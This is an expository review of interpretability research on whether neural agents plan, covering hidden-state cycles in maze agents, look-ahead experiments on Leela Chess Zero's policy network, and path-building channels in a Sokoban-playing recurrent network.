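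This result is more informative than the loops themselves. A network that only echoed its input would end up on the same orbit from every starting state. Since this one did not, its hidden state can retain a difference that the repeated observations do not erase, much as the one-bit memory does. However, many of the random starting states may be unlike any that the agent reaches in practice. Passing the filter is also weak evidence that an orbit stores the route, because the recorded actions came from the agent's own run, so the orbit it was on at the time should pass automatically.

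### Do the cycles mirror behaviour?

Li and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the arrangement of the cycles preserves the relations between behaviours. To compare routes, they turned each one into a map on a fixed grid, with values that are highest along the route and fall with distance from it, so similar routes produce similar maps. They represented each cycle by its centroid, the average of its hidden states.

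They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of hidden units and the weighted sum of map cells that correlate most strongly, then repeats this for further, independent pairs. With 20,000 routes per setting, the first ten correlations all exceeded 0.7. Distances between cycles also correlated with distances between routes, at 0.95 for Mamba agents in mazes and, in the game Jumper, 0.85 for Mamba agents and 0.75 for GRU agents.

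The centroid doesn't capture the shape of a cycle or the order of its states. It would be the same if the network ran through the cycle backwards. The match is therefore about where the cycles lie, although the study presents it as a finding about their geometry.

The match could also arise without any stored route. In the four-step example, the average hidden state is 0.5, twice the average observation, and this factor is the same for any repeating input. Similar routes tend to produce similar observations, so even a fading trace of past observations would place their cycles near each other. As a control, Li and colleagues generated random hidden states and adjusted them to produce the same actions as the trained agent. The correlations then dropped sharply after the first three, so the need to produce the right actions is not enough to explain the match. But the artificial states did not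 depend on observations, so the control does not rule out a fading trace.

Their best evidence is an experiment in which they altered the hidden states of GRU agents in mazes. Starting with a blank hidden state, an agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle on its best route. When they gave it a hidden state from an established cycle, it needed about 50. That result alone is unsurprising, since it recreates an ordinary later episode. But the agent still needed only about 50 steps when they kept just the dimensions that correlated best with behaviour and randomised the rest. When they randomised those dimensions and kept the rest, the agent again needed about 250 steps.

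So the agent uses information in these dimensions to avoid exploring the maze again. A record of only recent observations would be unlikely to save 200 steps, so this is good evidence that the agent remembers the maze or the route through it, at least in the one setting the researchers tested.

The transplant experiment is much weaker evidence that the cycle stores this memory. The researchers transplanted a single state rather than a loop, and they had found the important dimensions by comparing centroids. The hidden state may contain a steady part that indicates which route to take and another part that cycles because the observations do. The experiment would have given the same result if only the steady part mattered.

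### Evidence that a cycle stores a skill

One experiment that could separate these possibilities is to withhold the observations partway through a lap. If the hidden state contains the sequence of turns, it should continue through the cycle for at least a few steps, and the agent should make the next turns in the right order. If the observations drive the loop, the state should leave it and the sequence should break down. The result would need careful interpretation, because a blank observation may be unlike anything the network received in training.

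A researcher could also change the agent's place in the cycle. Suppose the agent normally turns left at step 5 and right at step 12. At step 5, at a junction where both turns are open, the researcher replaces the agent's hidden state with the one from step 12. If the position in the cycle guides the choice, the agent should turn right. To test whether the steady part of the hidden state selects the route, the researcher could keep the position in the cycle and swap in the steady part from another route.

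The transplant experiment would be more revealing if the memory came from a different maze. An agent with a stored route should then make specific mistakes, such as trying to turn where that maze had an opening. These mistakes would also help to show that the hidden state can misrepresent the maze the agent is in. If the agent only explored for longer, as it would with a blank memory, that would be evidence against a stored route.

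Li and colleagues further suggest that agents adapt to new tasks by moving smoothly between neighbouring cycles. If they are right, each cycle stores a skill, and the arrangement of the cycles also organises many skills. A memory halfway between the cycles for two routes should then help an agent most in a maze whose best route lies between those two routes, and less in a maze with an unrelated route, even one of the same length. The study's correlations make this prediction reasonable but do not test it.

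Even if all these experiments succeeded, the agent might have learned only a sequence of turns. To test whether it has learned more about the maze, a researcher could block its usual route once the cycle is established. The results would also apply only to tasks that repeat. Li and colleagues expect that agents in tasks without episodes may rely on fixed points or chaotic activity instead. The simulated foragers spend one long episode in each arena, so they have no regular restart to set the timing of a cycle.

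## Changing internal states: evidence from a chess network

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe can decode, researchers change its activations while it runs and see whether the output changes. Some of the most detailed work of this kind is on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine.

Leela normally combines a neural network with an external search that tries out moves and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. In the studies below, the researchers mostly run the policy network without the search. The network takes in a position and, after one pass through its 15 layers, outputs a probability for every legal move. If it looks ahead, it has to do so within that pass. A bot that played this way, with a slightly smaller version of the network, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is weaker than the best humans but far stronger than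 most amateurs.

The network learned to predict which moves an earlier engine's search had favoured. Training therefore pushed it to match the results of looking ahead, but it could have matched them just by learning which moves tend to work in which kinds of position.

Leela's network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board as a language model processes words, so each square has its own list of activations. The score for a move depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, so researchers have a good idea of where to look for information about a move. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a related network with the same design has internal features that correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and that these features are most active on the squares involved.

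### Three kinds of intervention

The usual measure of an intervention's effect is the change in the log-odds of the correct move. If the network gives that move probability p, then

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A drop of 1.88 lowers p from 50% to 13%, or from 99% to 94%. If the other moves' scores stay the same, the intervention has lowered the move's score by the same amount in both cases, even though the second change in p is much smaller.

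Let h be the activations of one square after one layer. Each method below changes h, then runs the remaining layers as usual.

- Ablation replaces h, or some part of it, with zero. If the correct move becomes less likely, the network was probably relying on what the researcher removed.
- Steering adds a chosen direction v, so that h becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. If v stands for caution, a negative α should make the network play more boldly.
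- Activation patching replaces h with the activations of the same square in a run on a different position. For example, a researcher might remove a pawn so that the best move no longer works, record h, and insert it into a run on the original position. If the log-odds fall, the original h contained information that distinguishes the two positions, and later layers used it.

### How interventions can mislead

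An intervention can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal running. Squares exchange information through attention heads. In each head, every square has 64 weights that determine how much information it takes from each square on the board, and these weights always add up to 1. If a researcher sets a weight of 0.7 to zero, the rest add up to only 0.3. If the network then chooses a worse move, the cause might be this unfamiliar state rather than the loss of specific information. Patching inserts activations that the network did produce, but it can also create an unfamiliar state because it combines one square from a board without the pawn with 63 squares from a board that has it.

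Ablation can also miss information that the network uses, because other pathways carry it too. Lin, Jin and colleagues give an example from a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They trained extra layers to reproduce the network's computations with a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any one square. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate on h7 because a bishop on d3 protects it there. Three features in different layers carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection in all three only lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.75% to 23.35%.

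When Lin and colleagues instead subtracted each feature's contribution twice, the probability fell to 0.7%. They take this as evidence that several features share the function. But subtracting a contribution once removes it, and subtracting it again pushes the activations equally far in the opposite direction. The probability may therefore have fallen partly because the network was in an unfamiliar state.

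Finally, a large effect may not be specific. Many kinds of damage to a network make it play worse, so a drop in log-odds is informative only when compared with the drop caused by similar damage elsewhere in the network.

### The squares of future moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) uses patching, ablation and a probe to test whether Leela's network considers future moves. In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The paper tests whether the network's choice of the knight move depends on the rook move that follows.

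They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line. To exclude easy puzzles, they discarded any in which a much smaller network gave one of the player's moves a probability above 10%. They then kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results therefore apply mainly to difficult sacrifices that Leela gets right.

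For patching, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for instance by removing a pawn. The change had to reduce Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10%, while lowering the move's log-odds in the smaller, weaker network by at most 0.2. The difference between the two boards was thus decisive for Leela but had little effect on the smaller network.

Jenner and colleagues then patched one square at a time in each layer. The effect was largest at the altered square in early layers and at the square where the first move lands in late layers. Neither result is evidence of looking ahead, because the inputs differ only at the altered square and the landing square directly determines the move's score.

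In the middle layers, however, the most important square was the one where the player's next piece would land, which is h4 in the example. Patching this follow-up square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the first move by 1.88 on average. Among the 61 squares other than these three, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. This demanding comparison makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But patching does not show what the information on h4 is about. It might be that a rook can mate there, or only that the square matters in an attack on the king.

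Next they investigated how this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 (L12H12) often moved information from the follow-up square to the first move's landing square. Setting the single weight connecting those squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights at once had a much smaller effect. Since zeroing 4,095 weights should disturb the network more, the difference is not well explained by the network being in an unfamiliar state.

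But this result held only for the most common kind of puzzle. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, zeroing the 4,095 other weights had the larger effect. The connection therefore looks like part of a mechanism for sacrifices, not a general mechanism for looking ahead.

The most specific evidence comes from 78 attention heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles whose best line continued after the follow-up move, the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information out of the follow-up square. They left the connection to the square the piece would come from intact, so the network could still use information about the move. If a rook was going to make the follow-up move, cutting the rook heads should remove information about what the rook would attack from its new square. Cutting the heads for the right piece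 lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect. The choice of the first move therefore depended on what a particular piece could do from a square it had not yet reached.

A probe also predicted the follow-up square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. This would be weaker evidence on its own, because the current position largely determines the follow-up move in these puzzles.

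An experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closer to showing what an activation stands for. In their mate-in-one position, a black rook on f7 defends a knight on g7 but not the pawn on h7. One feature is active on squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and here it was active on g7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, and several features related to a queen attack on h7 switched off. The network behaved as if the pawn were defended. This makes the feature a good candidate for a representation under Harding's criteria, which require that a state can be wrong. However, the experiment covers only one position, and the feature concerns the present board.

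### Longer lines and competing moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to lines of five and seven moves, counting both players' moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and accuracy for the seventh was low but still better than with a random network. Patching the square of the fifth move also affected the network's choice of first move in most kinds of position.

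The size of the effect depended on which moves landed on the same square. A later move mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had previously moved to. It mattered least when the player's later move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. This order seemed to hold for moves at different distances into the future, so Cruz suggests that the network reuses one mechanism for several future moves. But L12H12 was more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head was more important in other lines. When all three moves in a three-move puzzle landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

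Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play at a time. To test for alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which the network gave about equal probability. Patching the follow-up square of B often made A more likely, and vice versa. Cruz concludes that the network considers more than one line.

This is good evidence that later moves in both lines affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. Anything that makes B less likely makes other moves more likely, even if the network evaluates B without reference to A.

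Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the evaluations are mostly separate. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they identified the 100 features that most affected its probability. On average, 7% of all the features in the two sets were in both, and less than 2% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but those for the other move by 1.8%. A conventional chess program can also score its options separately and then choose the one with the highest score, so separate evaluation is not evidence against planning.

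### Reading a move from each layer

So far, the measure has been the network's final output. The logit lens instead shows which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method for language models in 2020. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek adapted it to the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026).

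To read layer 8, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the steps that rescale the activations between layers. They then fed the result into the network's usual output component, which computes the move probabilities. Unlike a probe, this method has no parameters to train, so it cannot learn to find the correct move by itself. Some other methods train a decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output, which tends to hide any disagreement between an early layer and the output.

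The logit lens is itself a drastic ablation, since it removes every later layer. An early layer might contain a good move in a form that only later layers can convert into a score. To check that the readings were meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play against each other:

| Point at which they read the move | Playing strength (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Input, before the first layer | 351 |
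| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13, the last but one | 1,670 |
| Final output | 2,268 |

The readings are not random, though the middle layers' moves are still poor. In one puzzle, the top moves in the early layers were simple captures, and the top move at layer 9 was a check that loses the queen. The final output was the correct knight sacrifice.

### Forgotten moves

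Sandmann and colleagues also found puzzles in which the network goes from the right answer to a wrong one. They applied Jenner's filters for difficulty, but kept positions in which some intermediate layer ranked the correct move first and the final output did not. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played. This produced 8,648 "forgotten" positions, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

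In one of them, the winning move is a rook sacrifice. It had a probability of 88% at layer 10 and 61% at layer 13, but only 12% in the final output, where a safer rook move led with 40%. The network also has a value head, a separate output that estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. The value head gave a 98% chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 74% chance of losing after the safer move.

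Some intermediate layers may have found the correct move by luck, since each layer is another chance to find it and most of the correct moves were checks or captures, which simple rules also favour. But luck in the early layers cannot explain the 63.4% of forgotten positions in which the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step. In those positions, only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, replaced the correct move.

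The researchers then repeated the look-ahead tests. Patching the follow-up square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Zeroing the connection in L12H12 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of positions. In 61.6% of positions, zeroing this connection had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together. Probes predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Part of this gap is probably due to the positions themselves, since probes on random networks also did worse on them.

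A further test examined whether this connection was responsible for the correct choice in the second-to-last layer. Among positions where that layer ranked the correct move first and patching had shown signs of look-ahead, cutting the connection displaced the move in 29.9%. In the remaining 70%, the choice may have depended on look-ahead through other pathways, or on a simple preference for checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues' claim that look-ahead "operates normally" in forgotten puzzles is well supported for the positions as a group, but may not be true of every one.

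A cognitive process can therefore influence an agent's action without determining it. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%, and cutting the connection in L12H12 reduced this to 1.0%. Information about the later move supported the correct move, but other influences outweighed it. We cannot predict what an agent will do just by finding a look-ahead mechanism, even if interventions confirm that the agent uses it. We also cannot infer from a missed checkmate that the network failed to look ahead.

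### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network missed these moves because its training target favoured other moves. They ran the search that generates the training targets on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it.

They suspected that the network had learned a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3%. To measure the preference, they used hand-written scores from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, such as one for king safety. If c is such a score and π(m) is the probability that a layer gives to move m, the layer's preference is

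Δc = Σ π(m) × [ c(after m) − c(before m) ]

If a layer gives 80% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 20% to one that worsens it by 30, its preference for king safety is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points. Early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

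To test whether this preference caused the errors, the researchers calculated which direction in the activations would increase it in the final output, then steered the network the opposite way. Reducing the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with a push half as long as a typical activation vector, worked best and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten positions. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength on a different set of puzzles, and random directions helped much less, so neither overfitting nor general disturbance explains the result.

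It is less clear that steering simply removed an obstacle to look-ahead. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The steered network solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which the reported rates imply is roughly 240 of the 519 gains. The correct move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice or another attacking move, so a push towards aggression could help even where the network had not found the solution. A sharper test would steer the network and cut the L12H12 connection at the same time. If a recovered move depended on look-ahead through that connection, the network should lose it again.

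Lin and colleagues found a similar error in their mate-in-one position. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 91.7%. Ablating the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. They attribute the low initial probability to the network overestimating defensive considerations, partly through a feature related to whether the queen is protected. But steering that feature directly raised the probability by only 3.6 percentage points, so something else must explain most of the effect.

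The last layer raises the network's strength by about 600 Elo points, so many of its changes must be improvements, and the preference for safe play is not simply a defect. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, though they ran the causal tests on only one network. They have not described how the network implements the preference.

### Does this amount to planning?

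In some positions, Leela's network does part of what a planning agent does. Information tied to a later move affects its choice of the first move, and the experiment on piece-specific heads suggests that the network uses information about what a piece could do after moving. Cruz's results suggest that it can do this for two lines of play at once.

However, the network might have learned many attacking patterns, each linking a first move to the square where the attack would finish. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The importance of particular patterns of squares, and of checkmate, fits this explanation. So does the lack of a clear causal role for the opponent's reply, although probes can decode it and the reply is fairly obvious in most of these puzzles. The researchers also decoded the squares of later moves, not the whole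 board that would result.

Pattern matching and planning may not be completely separate here. If a pattern links a sacrifice to the mate it allows, and no longer applies when a single pawn is missing, then matching it partly predicts the outcome. But a network that plans should also be able to reject an attractive line because of where it leads. One test would use sacrifices that look strong but fail to an unexpected reply. If the network avoids these sacrifices, but plays them when researchers alter only its information about the reply, that would be good evidence that it evaluates consequences.

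For now, "look-ahead" is a better term than "planning" for what the network does. The forgotten positions also show why a case for planning has to include the choice of move. Given the position after each move, the value head rated the correct move higher than the network's choice in 97% of these puzzles, so comparing those two outcomes would usually have corrected the policy network's error.

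## Reading a planning algorithm from the weights: the Sokoban agent

The experiments on Leela's network show that information about later moves affects its first move, but not how the network works those moves out. Researchers have traced part of such a procedure in the weights of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. This probably makes it the best-understood candidate for planning in a model-free agent.

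### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies normally have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, all of which the agent can see. The agent gets a large reward for finishing the level, a small reward for each box it puts on a target, and a small penalty for every step.

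Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the network that most later work studies, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its hidden state is a stack of grids, called channels, each with one cell for every square of the board. The standard version has three layers of 32 channels. It updates them three times before every move:

h(t+1) = f( f( f( h(t), o(t) ), o(t) ), o(t) )

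The layers compute new values with kernels, small arrays of weights applied the same way at every square. A 3-by-3 kernel combines the values at a square and its eight neighbours, so a pattern can spread by about one square per layer. The training was model-free, so the network had to learn any planning it does.

### Signs of planning in behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and improve when it has more time to think. The DRC solved 99% of test levels it had not seen in training. I2A, an agent built to simulate sequences of moves, solved 84%. When the researchers trained the DRC on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training ones, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes,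 but its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

Researchers gave the agent more time by making its first few actions have no effect while the network kept updating. With up to ten such steps, the DRC solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A recurrent network without the grid structure did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. The agent solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels. The extra time therefore seems to help partly by preventing an early push that makes the level unsolvable.

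Their agent also often walked in a small circle before touching any box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and about 75% of the early ones disappeared when the researchers gave the agent six free steps at the start. When they retrained the agent with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced many of its circling steps with waiting. This is good evidence that training rewarded the circling because it gave the network time to compute. A probe's predictions of which way the agent would push the boxes also improved faster during circles than at other times, but they started out worse and so had more room to improve.

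### Three conditions and two concepts

All of this could come from a process other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside a DRC. They call an agent a planner if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
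- The plans influence what it does.

They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of separate pieces of information about individual squares. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had five possible answers, the four directions and "never". It used only the 32 activations at the square in question, so it had just 160 weights.

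Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead of accuracy. It measures how well a probe identifies each of the five answers without false positives, and weights all five equally. The probes on the network's hidden state scored far higher than baseline probes trained on the board itself. Enlarging the input to a 3-by-3 patch improved the baseline a lot but barely improved the hidden-state probes, so the network seems to store information about each square at the matching position in its hidden state.

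The baseline shows that the network has brought information from elsewhere on the board to each square. The full board may still contain this information, because Sokoban has no hidden parts or chance events, so the board and the agent's policy together largely determine the future. Even so, this result is stronger than the decoding of future positions in the simulated foragers. No box has moved at the start of a level, so the network cannot predict a box's route by continuing its recent movement and has to compute something about that particular level.

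The decoded directions usually join up into paths from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing direction. Bush and colleagues watched these paths develop over successive updates. Some grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several grew at once. In one example, the decoded path first followed a blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. In another, the agent switched which target it would push a box to.

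These examples are the researchers' main evidence for the second condition, evaluation. They suggest that the network rejects bad plans, but the researchers selected them as illustrations. The network might also change a decoded path because it had not finished computing it, without assessing the first version.

Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra updates. The probes' F1 scores rose over these updates, which Bush and colleagues interpret as the plan improving. But the score measures agreement with what the agent later did, so it would also rise if the network were only settling on a bad plan. Real improvement is more likely because the agent succeeds more often when given extra time.

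### Making the agent take the longer route

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues steered the network by taking a probe's weight vector for an answer, such as "left", and adding it to the activations at a square. They built 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk to the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for it to push a box. They then reflected and rotated the levels to bring each set to 200.

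Left alone, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector at squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size:

| Layer altered | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
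|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' vectors clearly worked better than random ones, especially in the third layer. But the random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied greatly. Some disturbances on the short route may simply drive the agent away from it. The decoded plan also changed to the long route, at least in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, and this is stronger evidence than the agent's change of route alone.

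Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study seems to contradict the result for agent routes. In 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels, they changed the plan only at the current square and checked whether the next move changed to match. This worked 49.3% of the time when they altered a box's direction, but only 7.1% when they altered the agent's. When they counted a success if any of the alternative directions worked, the figures were 82.5% and 20.7%.

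The two studies are compatible if the network mostly plans for boxes and uses the agent's own path only when the agent is not pushing one. In Bush and colleagues' agent-route levels, the agent mainly walks without pushing a box. They also altered several squares and repeated most of the changes at every step, which leaves less contradictory information in the network.

In a last experiment, Bush and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured the probes' scores and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the copy solved when given five extra steps. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the copies benefited reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode the plan well. This fits the view that the network uses the extra time to improve the plan. But many abilities develop during early training, so the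 correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

### Channels that store future moves

A probe combines many activations, so it gives little idea of how the network computes them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) found that they could do without probes because many individual channels already correspond to a direction of movement. They call these path channels. If a "box right" channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from that square when a box is there.

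They inspected all 96 channels and found 20 for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine directions. Of the remaining 37, eight pick out the next action, eight mainly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning. Short-term path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term ones predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, then passes it to the short-term channel.

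To test whether the network uses these channels as a memory, the researchers erased the channels' previous values and let the network recompute them from the current observation. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. This is strong evidence that the path channels carry most of the information the agent needs to keep from one update to the next.

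Taufeeque and colleagues also changed individual channels to make the agent take a different action, in 10,000 situations. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels. It worked up to 99.7% of the time with the channels that hold the next action, but these feed almost directly into the output, so the result is weak evidence about planning. They conclude that probes had mixed the causally important channels with others that only correlate with them. The channels did much better than the probe for agent moves, at 53.2% against 20.7%, but only slightly better for box moves, at 86.3% against 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error.

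### How the weights extend a path

Because individual channels represent moves, we can read the kernels between them as rules about moves. In the first rule, kernels that receive the board image start a path by activating path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.

Other kernels then extend the activation. A box pushed right lands on the next square and can continue from there, so a forward kernel in the "box right" channel passes activation one square to the right. A backward kernel passes it one square to the left, since a box that has to be pushed right from one square could have come from the square before. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and the target is on square 6, so the agent has to push right from each of squares 1 to 5. If activation starts at squares 1 and 5, one extension from each end adds squares 2 and 4, and the next adds square 3. Working from only one end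 would take four extensions.

Turning works the same way, except that the kernel passes activation from one direction's channel to another's. The weights for turning are smaller than those for going straight, so a path tends to turn only where it can't continue straight.

Walls and targets add negative values, which stop a path from growing through them. The same kernels can then carry the negative values back along the path. Suppose the kernel's weight is 0.5, a wall square has an activation of −2, and there are no other inputs. The wall adds −1 to the square before it. If that square was at 0.6, it drops to −0.4, and at the next update it adds −0.2 to the square before that. A path into a dead end can therefore disappear from the end backwards without a separate backtracking mechanism.

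Finally, paths compete through the short-term channels. At each square, the channel for one direction tends to strengthen itself and weaken the others, so a small difference between two directions grows until only one is left. The long-term channels don't compete this way, so the agent can keep a later plan while it carries out an earlier one.

### One path built and another pruned

Taufeeque and colleagues trace all of this in a simple level where a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down then right or right then down.

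At the second update of the first step, both routes are partly visible in the path channels, with activation near the box and near the target. At the box's own square, "down" and "right" are about equally active. Over the following updates, the straight kernels lengthen the segments and the turning kernels carry them around the corners. Four updates after this initial state, "down" has won at the box's square because its self-strengthening weights are slightly larger than those for "right". The right-then-down route then fades, while the other becomes stable along its whole length.

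To check that competition was responsible, the researchers removed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good paths. Both routes then stayed active. This is causal evidence, which a correlation between the weights and the behaviour could not have provided.

A path takes longer to prune when it runs into a wall. In a larger, 20-by-20 level, the path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the straight kernels are stronger. It turned at one wall and then ran into another. Negative activation spread back to the junction and weakened the direction the path had taken. The other direction then became active, and the path from the target met the path from the box.

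When the researchers made the negative values at the last wall positive, the network tried to join the two paths through the wall instead of backtracking. They repeated the test in 512 levels, on squares where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The change prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers attribute the difference to competition and to rules against getting boxes stuck, both of which also weaken short-term paths. So the mechanism seems general for long-term plans but is only one of several that prune short-term ones.

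### The three conditions against the evidence

The case for the first condition, forming plans, is very strong. The path channels contain sequences of future moves, which the network assembles from parts and keeps from one step to the next. The channels also meet Harding's criteria for a representation, because they carry information about where boxes will go, the network uses that information, and the information can be wrong, as when the altered network ran a path through a wall.

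The evidence that these plans influence action is nearly as good for boxes, but the effect of plans for the agent's own path depends much more on the situation.

It is less clear whether the network evaluates plans. It does respond to one kind of consequence, running into an obstacle. The extension kernels also amount to part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network holds several plans at once, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search by generating plans, predicting their value and choosing the best. But the later work shows that it can hold two alternatives at once and settle on one.

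However, the network does not seem to choose a path by comparing outcomes. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a hidden state with two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The agent usually finds short routes because they tend to connect first, not because the path channels count steps.

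Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations in the path channels to an estimate of how good each move is, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the path with the stronger activations wins. They also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that pursues a goal through internal optimisation. Comparing the activations to an estimate of move quality is reasonable when one path is feasible and the other is not. When both are feasible, the strength of the activations partly reflects which path formed first and built-in biases such as the preference for "down". The network also produces a separate estimate of future reward, which probably reflects the number of squares in the plan, but the competition they describe does not depend on it.

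The agent therefore plans in a limited sense. It forms possible courses of action, predicts where they lead and drops the blocked ones. This is more than marking dead ends in a maze, because the activations represent particular moves and complete alternatives can compete. But this conclusion counts checking whether a path works as "evaluates" in the second condition. If the condition requires the network to compare the value of different outcomes, nobody has yet shown that the agent meets it.

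### What the explanation leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how the agent decides which box to push at a given time. Sometimes it pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. The path kernels do not explain this. In one level the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, so the plans for different boxes may not be well coordinated. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

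The labels are approximate too. The researchers predicted each channel's activity from the contents of the board and the future moves. Their predictions correlated at 66% with the activity of the box channels and 51% with that of the agent channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, partly because the channels also represent plans that the agent later rejects. The correlation was still 40% for the 21 unlabelled channels, so they may be relevant too.

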